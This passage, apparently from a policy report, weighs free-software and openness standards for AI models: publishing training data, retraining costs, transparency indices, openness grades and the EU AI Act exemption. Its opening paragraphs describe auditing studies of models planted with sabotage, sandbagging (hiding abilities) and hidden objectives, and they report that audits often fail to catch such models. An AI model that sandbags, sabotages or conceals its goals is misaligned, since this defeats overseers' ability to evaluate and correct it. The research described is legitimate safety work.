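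Audit results also depend on how well a model conceals its behavior. In an auditing game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent correctly classified all five models. Three of the models made little effort to hide their sabotage, but the agent alone caught only one of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that even a team with access to model internals could not reliably identify models that hid their abilities.

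An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, even if the auditors have the weights. Searching the training data can also miss problems. In all these games, researchers planted the behavior using material made for the purpose, which is easier to recognize than the millions of ordinary documents that might gradually produce a similar tendency.

### Which access answers which question

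The FSF's main concern is control, but there is better evidence that releasing training data helps people inspect a model than that it helps them control it. People who will never retrain a model can still use its training data to check the developer's test scores or find out whether the data includes their own writing. The data cannot replace the weights, however, because nobody can tell how a model will behave just by examining its training data.

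| Question | Paid service | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing the prompt change the answer? | Yes, while the model stays the same | Yes, repeatably | No |
| Which internal features contributed to an answer? | No | In part, mostly for small models and simple tasks | No |
| Has the model memorized a known text? | Sometimes, by prompting | Usually | Shows only whether the text was there |
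| Was a text in the training data? | Rarely | Sometimes, if the model memorized it | Yes |
| Were test questions in the training data? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes if copied exactly, often if reworded |
| Where does the wording of an answer appear in the training data? | Only if the company offers a search | No | Yes, for exact matches |
| Which documents caused an answer? | No | Not alone | Only together with the weights, at high cost |
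| Does the model have a hidden behavior? | Sometimes | Sometimes, with more ways to look | Can supply clues, which the auditor must test on the model |

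## Whether complete training data can be published and used

Auditors can search a model's training data only if its developer publishes it, and most developers don't. According to Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The FSF asks for the data itself, under free terms. One objection is that nobody can meet this standard, because developers often have no right to publish the data and few people could afford to retrain a model with it.

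### Obstacles to publishing the data

Copyright affects the most text. Most writing on the web belongs to people who never gave anyone permission to republish it. As the Open Source Initiative argues, a legal right to train on such text often doesn't include a right to share it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) notes that copyright complaints have already led to takedowns of data sets such as the Pile, a well-known collection of training text. It also cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars, so a developer can't simply buy the rights to everything.

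Personal data is harder to find than copyrighted text. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical histories, sometimes posted by someone other than the person they describe. European law lets people demand that their data be erased in some circumstances. A developer can delete its own copy but not the copies that others have downloaded, so it has to remove personal data before publication.

The Swiss team behind the two Apertus language models tried to remove personal details from its training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The program recognizes these details by their fixed formats, so it would leave in a sentence about a neighbor's cancer treatment. The team also skipped this step for mathematics and code, where the program flagged too many harmless strings.

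A developer can avoid distributing other people's text by publishing a list of web addresses instead, but web pages disappear. If 5% of the pages went offline each year, only 77% would be left after five years. Scripts that process a fixed public archive last longer, and the Apertus team uses them to let others recreate its data. However, one of the team's filters relied on robots.txt files, where website owners list the crawlers they want to keep out, and these files can change. The team collected them in January 2025 from the largest sites that were still online. If a site blocked AI crawlers at that time, the team removed all of its pages from the archive, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

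Recreating the data exactly requires the robots.txt files from January 2025, because filtering with today's files would remove a different set of pages. It also requires ignoring every site owner who has opted out since then. If a developer respects those later opt-outs, the published data will no longer match the data the model was trained on.

Licensed sources raise a simpler problem. A newspaper that sells its archive for training is unlikely to let the buyer give it away, because the next buyer would have no reason to pay. But the developer could have turned down that contract and accepted a somewhat worse model. The choice is harder when nothing can replace the private data, as with the hospital's scans.

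Companies also have commercial reasons, separate from any legal obstacle, to keep their training data secret. They spend a lot of money working out which sources to use and how often to repeat them, and publishing the result would help their competitors. Secrecy also makes it harder for authors to prove that a company copied their work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of illegal material. A company that publishes its data gives potential plaintiffs a searchable list, so developers who disclose nothing can end up legally better off. The FSF has little reason to make an exception for trade secrets, since Xerox could have used the same argument to withhold the source code of its printer software.

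### Downloadable data and free data

Putting training data online does not make it free in the FSF's sense. Many developers release large web collections under a license called ODC-By. Ai2 did so with Dolma, which it used to train the first OLMo models. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this license covers the collection and not the documents in it. The developer is like the editor of an anthology, who can license the selection of poems but not the poems themselves.

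Suppose Dolma contains a novelist's blog post. Anyone can download the collection and find the post. But someone who wants to publish an edited version needs the novelist's permission or an exception in copyright law, and Ai2 can't grant either. The collection is very useful for inspection, but its users lack freedoms 2 and 3 for much of what it contains.

Free licenses on individual documents aren't always reliable either. People sometimes upload other people's work with a free license attached, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". The researchers left out several existing collections because they could not be confident that the license information came from the copyright holders.

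### The models that come closest

Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is the easiest of the large fully open models to inspect. The paper *Olmo 3* lists the exact mix of text used at each stage, the larger pools it came from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone), and every intermediate checkpoint. Most of the text comes from web pages, scientific papers and code repositories, and much of it is therefore still under its authors' copyright. Nextcloud, which makes open source software for file sharing and collaboration, gave the model its highest rating for ethical AI, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*.

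Apertus is a project of two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Only parts of its training data, such as the code, are permissively licensed, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the training data as a whole that way. For ordinary web pages, they checked whether the owner had blocked AI crawlers, and if they couldn't get a site's robots.txt file, they treated its pages as usable. An owner who hasn't objected to crawling has not given anyone the right to modify and republish the text.

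The Apertus team also tried to stop its models from reciting their training text. About 2% of the tokens were left out of the training loss, so the models were not trained to predict them. A rule decided whether to leave out each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so identical copies of a passage had the same gaps. The team then planted passages from old books in the data, some of them 128 times, and found that the models generally recited them no better than passages they had never been trained on. The exceptions were famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many copies of these with different line breaks, which moved the gaps, so the models could learn from one copy the words left out of another. This method helps protect authors from models that recite their work, but anyone who runs the scripts still gets the full text.

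Comma is the only one of the three whose developers set out to use only free data. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The text comes from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, scientific papers, free software and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. For web pages, they searched for Creative Commons license notices. Because a notice may apply only to one photograph on a page, they checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept those where the notice covered everything on the site.

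| | Olmo 3 | Apertus | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion and 32 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | About 6 trillion | 15 trillion | 1 trillion or 2 trillion |
| How users get the data | Download it | Run the team's scripts on public collections | Download it |
| Terms for individual documents | Often the author's ordinary copyright | Often the author's ordinary copyright, but free licenses for code | Free license or public domain |
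| What the developers hold back | Nothing they mention | The assembled text, which the scripts recreate | Nothing they mention |

Ai2 tested Olmo 3 and Apertus beside open-weight models of similar size. These are average scores for the base models, before fine-tuning:

| Type of test | Olmo 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 63.2 | 39.7 | 62.0 |
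| Code | 39.7 | 41.6 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 74.5 | 80.2 | 70.0 | 80.1 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| Answers in the model's own words | 79.8 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 81.6 |

Olmo 3 trails Gemma by the widest margin in science. It leads in the last row only because Gemma scored 12.4 on one test, CoQA. Without that test, Gemma would be slightly ahead. Ai2 also used these tests to guide Olmo's development, which may have inflated its scores, but the two models were close on four other tests that Ai2 had set aside until after the release. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version trained to reason step by step, scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for the open-weight Qwen 3 32B. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 57.5 and Qwen scored 67.3.

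Apertus did much worse than Llama 3.1, which was more than a year older. Publishing the data does not seem to be the reason, because another fully open 70-billion-weight model, K2-V2, beat Llama in both mathematics and code. Ai2's tests also don't measure what Apertus does best, which is work in many languages. About 40% of its training text, which covers 1,811 languages, is not in English. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus four million times in the year after its launch, but that its weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive. Version 1.5, from July 2026, can also interpret images, and Public AI, a nonprofit that runs the model for the public, describes it as "still fully open". The scores in the table are for the first version.

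Comma did better on more than half of Kandpal and colleagues' tests than models from 2023 and 2024 trained with similar resources, such as the first Llama. It was especially good at code. Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the same year as Comma, did better on most tests, but its developers had trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Kandpal and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their training text. The model trained on free text beat one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, on two tests of academic knowledge, but did significantly worse on everyday common sense. Models seem to learn this common sense from personal blogs, hobby pages and sports coverage, which few people release under free licenses.

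Free text is also scarce. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Comma's developers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Comma shows that developers can train a small, useful model on free data, as the FSF demands. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for a model as capable as the best open-weight ones, and there may not be enough free text to train one.

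### The model Stallman may have meant

The unnamed language model that Stallman mentioned to Hall in August 2026 may be one of these three, but the available evidence is not enough to identify it. Apertus fits the timing, since version 1.5 came out a few weeks before the interview. But Stallman said only that he had heard of the model since January, so it could be older, and Olmo 3 is just as plausible. If he meant that all the training data is free, Comma fits best, and the other two would probably fail once the FSF looked at the licenses of individual web pages.

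### What it costs to retrain

Ai2 took about 56 days to train and test the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think on 1,024 H100s, a common type of data-center GPU. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that *Olmo 3* uses, this comes to:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours ≈ $2.75 million

The figure leaves out salaries and most of the research behind the recipe, which Ai2 had developed on smaller models. Someone retraining Olmo with a few documents removed could reuse that recipe.

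Fine-tuning was a small part of the total. In one stage, Ai2 did four runs in parallel with different learning rates. Each used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which is 9,216 GPU-hours or about $18,000. Even one of these runs is much larger than most users need, because it was meant to teach a base model to reason.

Ai2 reports that each GPU processed 1,960 tokens per second when training the 32-billion-weight model. A more typical job might use 40,000 examples, as many as Perplexity used to remove R1's censorship, each 2,000 tokens long. At Ai2's speed, one pass through these 80 million tokens would take about 11 GPU-hours and cost $23. Failed attempts, testing and writing good examples would probably cost far more than the computing.

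| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run of Apertus 70B | About 6,000,000 | $12 million |
| All training of Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| Pretraining of Olmo 3 7B (estimate) | 214,000 | $428,000 |
| Pretraining of a 7B model on 1 trillion tokens, as for Comma (estimate) | 36,000 | $72,000 |
| Last 100 billion tokens of general training for Olmo 3 32B (estimate) | 14,000 | $28,000 |
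| One of Ai2's large fine-tuning runs | 9,216 | $18,000 |
| Fine-tuning a 32B model on 40,000 examples (estimate) | 11 | $23 |

The estimates use Ai2's speeds for models of the same size. Apertus ran on a different type of GPU, so its cost is only a rough comparison.

Published checkpoints give users options between fine-tuning a model and retraining it from scratch. A user who objects to documents used in the last part of Olmo's general training can remove them and repeat that part from the preceding checkpoint, for about 1% of the cost of full retraining. This won't help if the same material also appears in the earlier data, which the user can search to check.

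Small models are cheap enough to retrain completely. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Even at $6 per GPU-hour, to allow for these newer and more expensive GPUs, the run would cost about $1,150. Pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines and would cost about $129,000 at the same price. The largest model scored 56.5 on Ai2's tests, almost the same as the slightly larger SmolLM3 3B.

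### Who can use the right to retrain

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness by itself does little to change who controls AI, because a few large companies control most of the computing power needed to create a model. Openness can let outsiders examine a model, reuse it and build on it. It can also benefit these companies when outsiders improve the open tools that their products depend on.

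The costs above support this argument as applied to retraining, but not to fine-tuning. An individual with Olmo's complete training inputs would have to spend $2.75 million to exercise the right to retrain it in full, whereas fine-tuning may cost less than a restaurant meal. The argument also concerns a different kind of control from the FSF's. A person can fully control the copy of Olmo on her own computer and still have no influence over which models companies build or which ones her employer and bank use.

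A community or public body can use the right to retrain a model from its published data, even when no individual can. For example, the developers of Apertus trained it on Alps, a publicly funded Swiss supercomputer with 10,752 GPUs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 of them. A national health service could take the published inputs, add medical texts in its own language, retrain the model and share the result with every hospital, so that no hospital would have to pay for it alone. Ordinary free software works similarly, since most of its users can't program and rely on changes that other people make.

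The comparison has a limit. A volunteer can fix a program in an afternoon and anyone can compile the result for almost nothing, but each full retraining of a large model costs millions. The right to retrain therefore works more like a vote on public spending than like the freedom to edit a program, because someone has to decide which changes justify the expense, and a small group with an unusual complaint may never get a run.

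Public supercomputers don't make their owners independent of large companies either. Alps, one of the most powerful computers in the world, uses Nvidia's chips. During the training of Apertus, its engineers found a memory problem that only a driver update could fully solve, so they had to work around it. Their position was a little like that of the MIT programmers with the Xerox printer.

Publishing training data does not redistribute computing power, as Widder, Whittaker and West point out, but a public body that has the computing power still needs the data. Without Olmo's training inputs, the health service would have to collect trillions of tokens and develop its own training recipe before it could begin.

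### Whether an outsider can rebuild the same weights

Retraining on unchanged data should in theory reproduce the published weights, but reproducing them is very difficult in practice for a large model, even if the developer has released everything and fixed the random seeds.

Training a model twice on the same data can produce different weights, partly because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In training, thousands of GPUs add up their results in an order that can vary from run to run. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so the differences can grow.

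Long training runs also have complicated histories. The Apertus team changed the number of GPUs during training, replaced software that kept crashing, and restarted after failures. It also tried a faster number format, but the model's error jumped after about 300 billion tokens, so the team went back to an earlier state. To reproduce the final weights, an outsider would have to repeat every step that affected them, using equivalent hardware.

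Reproducing a model's weights exactly by retraining it on the published data would matter mainly to auditors. It would prove that the developer had published the real training data and had not left out, say, a set of advertisements. Programmers verify ordinary software in a similar way, by compiling the published source and checking that the result matches the developer's program bit for bit.

Checkpoints make a weaker test possible. Ai2 saved most of the Olmicro checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and researchers can resume training from any of them. An auditor could train from one checkpoint to the next on the published data and see whether the result is close to Ai2's. For a model the size of Olmo 3 32B, 1,000 steps would take about 1,100 GPU-hours and cost roughly $2,300. The auditor would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and the test might miss a few planted documents if they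 change the weights by less than rounding does.

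## Openness and transparency as different standards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses "transparency" for public access to information and "openness" for public access to at least the weights. It separates the two because a company can publish a detailed account of a model without releasing any files. For most models, people have only the company's own account. However, an auditor who retrains an Olmicro model from one checkpoint to the next can test whether Ai2 published the right data.

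Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, keeps the weights of its Palmyra X5 model private but has disclosed that the model cost about $7 million to $8 million to build, and how much computing power, energy and water the training used. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1, but the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models found that the company had not named the data sets, licensed sources or web crawler behind the training text. The center's transparency index, which it produces with researchers from MIT and Princeton, gave Writer 72 points out of 100 and DeepSeek 32.

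### Accountability without source code

People who distrust an automated decision often ask to see the code. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in the law journal article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding decision makers to account.

Publishing source code is not sufficient for transparency because even experts can read code without seeing what it will do. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many web servers use for encryption. The flaw was in public source code for more than two years before anyone reported it. Published code may also differ from the code used to make a decision. And if a program picks winners by lottery, no one can tell from its code whether officials ran it once or kept running it until a friend won.

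It is not necessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a secret program. Suppose a bank wants to keep its loan-scoring rule, f, private but show that it treats applicants consistently:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank picks a long random number, r, and publishes c = H(f, r). H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Nobody can work out f from c, and the bank can't find a second rule that gives the same c.
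2. When the bank decides on an application, x, it sends the applicant the decision, y, with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that y = f(x) for the same f that went into c, and reveals nothing else about f.
3. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof with a public program. If the bank used a different rule for her, the check fails.

The proof gives a refused applicant something the four freedoms don't, since they protect the bank as the model's user. But it shows only that the bank followed its rule, so a rule that deducts points from every woman would pass. To detect such a rule, someone has to examine it, compare the decisions for men and women, or make the bank prove a further property that an outsider has chosen. The proofs also take far more computing than the decisions themselves, so they suit a short scoring rule better than a large language model.

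Kroll and colleagues were writing about accountability, and their argument does not address the FSF's main reason for wanting source code, which is that users need it to change the software. An applicant can use a proof to check that the bank followed its rule, but the proof doesn't help a bank that has bought a faulty model and wants to repair it.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Someone who shares the FSF's outlook can reply that most disclosures come without proof, so the public has to take them on trust. The transparency index offers good evidence for this. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed, 12 published results from tests of their model's abilities, but only IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Four companies released the results of risk tests along with the model, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's.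 None published repeatable tests of its safeguards, and none disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

A company also cannot disclose what it does not know. Ai2 did not know that test questions had got through its filter for Olmo 3's data, so a transparency report written at the time would have described the filter accurately but left readers believing that it had caught the test questions. Similarly, a developer could not report a hidden objective, like the one in Anthropic's auditing game, without knowing that the model had it.

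Other facts do not appear in any file that a developer could release. Nobody could learn from Olmo 3's complete training inputs how many people had used the model for fraud, what Ai2 did about it, or whether an employee who raised the alarm would keep their job. A company can answer those questions about a closed model, and often only the company can. Developers of closed models should in principle know more about how their models are used, because the text passes through their servers. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, whereas a developer whose model runs on other people's computers mostly can't see what they do with it.

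### How the index awards points

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Thirty-four are about the resources that went into a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Thirty are about the model itself, including its tests, risks and release, and 36 are about what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company handles misuse. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the rest by discussion and then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

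DeepSeek's report shows how strict the scoring is. The first question is about how the company acquired its data. DeepSeek had said that its base model was trained on web pages and e-books, but it got no point because it did not say whether it had crawled them itself or used existing collections, and did not make clear what data it used for later training. It did get points for explaining how it used its own models to generate training examples and for describing in general terms how it filtered its data. It earned 5 of the 20 points for data.

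Publishing the weights earns one point directly. It may make a few others easier to get, such as the one for describing the architecture, but a company could release everything needed to run and fine-tune a model and still score close to zero. A company can also earn some points by stating that a contract forbids it to answer. The researchers chose this rule so that companies would not lose points for information they can't give, but as a result, a high score doesn't always mean that the public has learned the facts.

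### Open-weight and closed developers compared

Five of the 13 companies released the weights of their flagship model: IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Their average score was

(95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) / 5 = 50

The eight closed developers averaged about 35, which makes the open developers clearly more transparent on average, but the closed developers had the higher median, 37 to 32. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open average, while Midjourney and xAI, with 14 points each, lower the closed one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are much more widely known than IBM's, all scored below OpenAI.

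The table gives the percentage of points that three open-weight and three closed models earned on four topics, followed by the company's total.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Llama 4 (open) | IBM Granite 3.3 (open) | Claude 4 (closed) | OpenAI o3 (closed) | Palmyra X5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its data | 17% | 33% | 100% | 25% | 8% | 58% |
| Computing power for training | 44% | 22% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
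| Risks | 20% | 20% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 29% | 100% | 57% | 71% | 86% |
| Total out of 100 | 32 | 31 | 95 | 46 | 35 | 72 |

DeepSeek discloses more than Anthropic or OpenAI about the computing behind its model, but much less about risks and monitoring. Its disclosures are more useful for estimating what R1 cost to train than for reporting a dangerous flaw in it. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers partly explain this pattern, since the three top scorers all sell mainly to companies, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products and want to know what they are buying.

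Open developers used to have a more consistent advantage. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, reported that they earned 53% of the points for resources, compared with 9% for closed developers. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the median open developer was still 5.5 points ahead overall. By 2025 it was 5 points behind. This is weak evidence of a decline in openness, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and 55 of the 100 questions were new to the index. The stricter questions probably also explain some of the drop in the average for all companies, from 58 to 41. But some companies did withdraw information, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

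The comparison leaves out the developers that would matter most to the FSF, such as Ai2 and the Swiss universities behind Apertus, because the index covers only companies. A company's score also doesn't reflect what outsiders discover about its models. DeepSeek never announced that R1 gives stock answers about Taiwan. Researchers could measure this because they had the weights, but R1's score would have been the same if they had been unable to.

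### Grading DeepSeek-R1

The transparency index measures what companies tell the public. Other schemes grade what they release. *The Model Openness Framework* sorts models into three classes, and each class includes everything in the one below:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
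| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that processed it, a research paper, and checkpoints from training |

The framework grades releases only on completeness. Like the FSF, it treats a license as either acceptable or not. If the license for a required part restricts use, that part does not count toward the model's class, and a model without openly licensed weights gets no class. Llama 4 therefore gets none, whatever else Meta publishes. The exception is the training data in Class I, which may come under any license or none, so the copyrighted web pages in Olmo 3's data would not count against it.

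DeepSeek-R1 is in Class III, according to Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*, a blog post that consulted the framework's online rating tool. But Class III requires a data card, which summarizes what the training data contains. The developer may include it in another document, but European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* found no data card and nothing about the data in DeepSeek's paper on R1. By a strict reading of the framework's rules, R1 would have no class.

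The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded academic project, assesses models on 14 criteria covering the data, weights and code, the quality of the documentation, and how people can get and use the model. For each criterion, contributors mark the model open, partial or closed and link to the evidence. They note that R1's base and final weights are available, that R1 is under the MIT license, and that the base model's report describes the architecture in fair detail. But they also note that the public repository contains no training code, and that DeepSeek disclosed only the size and languages of the pretraining data, 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. The notes need updating because they list no peer-reviewed paper, and *Nature* has published one.

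As of August 27, 2026, R1 ranked 66th of the 123 model families in the European Open Source AI Index, whose list appears to run from most to least open. Apertus was 2nd, OLMo 4th, gpt-oss 61st and Llama 4 86th. IBM's Granite was 71st, below R1, although IBM's transparency score was almost three times DeepSeek's. The two projects looked at different versions of Granite, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company can evidently answer nearly every question about a model without releasing what would raise the model's openness ranking.

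In January 2025, the European Open Source AI Index called DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights'" and too closed for serious auditing. The "open weights" description is still accurate, but the Index was too pessimistic about auditing, since researchers later learned a lot about R1's censorship from its weights. Questions about R1's training data still can't be seriously audited.

A single number or rank can hide what a release is missing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes another scheme in its *Openness Index Methodology*. The scheme adds up points for the parts of a release and converts the total to a scale of 100. Training data accounts for up to 6 of the 18 points, so a developer that kept all its data secret could in principle still get 12/18, or 67 out of 100. That looks respectable to a reader who doesn't check which points are missing. Classes avoid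 this problem because a release without its training data can't qualify for Class I, however much extra documentation it includes.

### Why the FSF refuses to grade

The FSF's reasons for rejecting what is "almost free" long predate language models. In *Avoiding Ruinous Compromises*, Stallman (2008) accepts that a movement must compromise, noting that the FSF lets nonfree programs use some of its free libraries because a ban would only drive developers to proprietary ones. He objects to compromises that work against the goal in the long run. If the FSF endorsed a GNU/Linux distribution with a few nonfree drivers, he argues, more people might install it, but they would learn to judge software by convenience and would leave for anything more convenient. He adds that people who steer others toward nonfree software tend to stop calling it unethical, because they adjust their values to fit what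 they do.

The Free Software Foundation still makes practical allowances for users. For events where volunteers help newcomers install GNU/Linux, it suggests that the organizers install a free system and then have someone in a devil mask offer the nonfree drivers the computer needs. The newcomer gets a working computer and is told openly that the drivers are nonfree.

The Model Openness Framework shows how grading openness can lower the standard for it. Its bottom class, Class III, is called "Open Model", so a company that withholds its data and training code can still advertise an open model with the Linux Foundation's approval. By the framework's own account, a Class III release doesn't give outsiders enough to confirm all of the producer's claims. Few customers will read that far, and a company that can already call its model open has less reason to work toward Class I, the top class.

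Grades can also push companies to disclose more. While the 2024 transparency index was under way, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. A free-or-nonfree verdict would not have shown any of this, because the company's classification would have stayed the same. But the pressure seems to fade. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and Mistral's by 37.

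A pass-or-fail verdict also gives the Free Software Foundation (FSF) little reason to collect details that would help people choose between two models that both fail. The FSF says that once it knows some reasons to reject a distribution, it stops looking for others.

The FSF is concerned about implying approval, though, and a detailed description need not do that. It already describes distributions in this way. For example, it says Fedora has a clear policy that its developers seem to follow carefully, but rejects Fedora because the policy permits some nonfree firmware. It could likewise publish a list of what each model lacks, and call a model "free" only if it lacks nothing. Nothing in Stallman's argument is a reason against this, and the list would be more useful than silence about every model that fails.

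### The European Union's exemption

Legislators have to decide what a developer gets in return for being open. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives makers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) four basic duties under its Article 53:

- to keep technical documentation that regulators can request;
- to give documentation to companies that build the model into their products;
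- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They do not have to release the training data or the training code.

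The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, as the Act's preamble explains, a free license does not necessarily reveal much about what a model learned from or whether its maker respected copyright. The legislators therefore treated openness and transparency as separate for these duties, but for the other two they assumed that an open release already provides enough transparency. That assumption is harder to defend when DeepSeek scores 32 out of 100 for transparency. A company that builds on an exempt model can test the weights itself, but it has no right to ask the developer about known weaknesses.

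The European Commission published guidelines on these rules on July 18, 2025. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines exclude licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use, cap the number of users, or require a separate commercial license for certain uses. Llama 4 fails because of its threshold of 700 million users. Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3 and Ergo should fail too because their licenses limit hosting companies. However, the guidelines allow proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A narrowly written Responsible AI License might therefore qualify, although the FSF and the Open Source Initiative would both reject it.

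People who exercise Freedom 1 by modifying a model usually take on no duties. Under the guidelines, they count as the maker of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, that threshold would be roughly 460,000 GPU-hours, compared with 11 for the fine-tuning job estimated earlier.

The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for models that use all their weights on every token is six operations per weight per token, so for the larger Apertus model:

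6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Apertus stays below the threshold. A model with twice as many weights, trained on the same text, would exceed it and have to give regulators full documentation and risk assessments, even if its developers had published everything. The FSF's definition has no such threshold because it concerns users' rights rather than what a model might do to other people.

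### What the public gets to see

Most of the documentation that the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend in which voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern non-public disclosure. The main exception is the training summary, which is public. The Commission issued a template for it on July 24, 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Developers must name the large public data sets they used and list the websites that supplied the most text, but they can describe much of the rest in general terms. A newspaper could probably find out from the summary whether a company had crawled its site, but a novelist with a small blog could not. The summary also lacks the detail needed to rebuild the data.

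These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay does not affect model developers' duties. Models released before August 2, 2025, including R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. gpt-oss does not qualify for this grace period because OpenAI released it three days after the cutoff.

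| | EU exemption | Open Source Initiative | FSF's preliminary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Required |
| Training data | Public summary, as for every developer | Description good enough to build an equivalent system | All of it, free |
| Bans on particular uses | Narrow safety terms allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
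| DeepSeek-R1 | Probably qualifies | Not open source | Nonfree |

The EU's standard is the least demanding of the three, but a developer that fails it must write more documentation, whereas one that fails the FSF's test loses only a label. The EU can also compel DeepSeek to publish something about its training data as a condition of offering R1 in Europe, which neither the FSF nor the Open Source Initiative can do. The weakness of the EU's approach is its incentive, because a company that posts its weights under the MIT license has to explain less than an equally secretive company that doesn't, and a regulator can't get the missing documentation from the weights.
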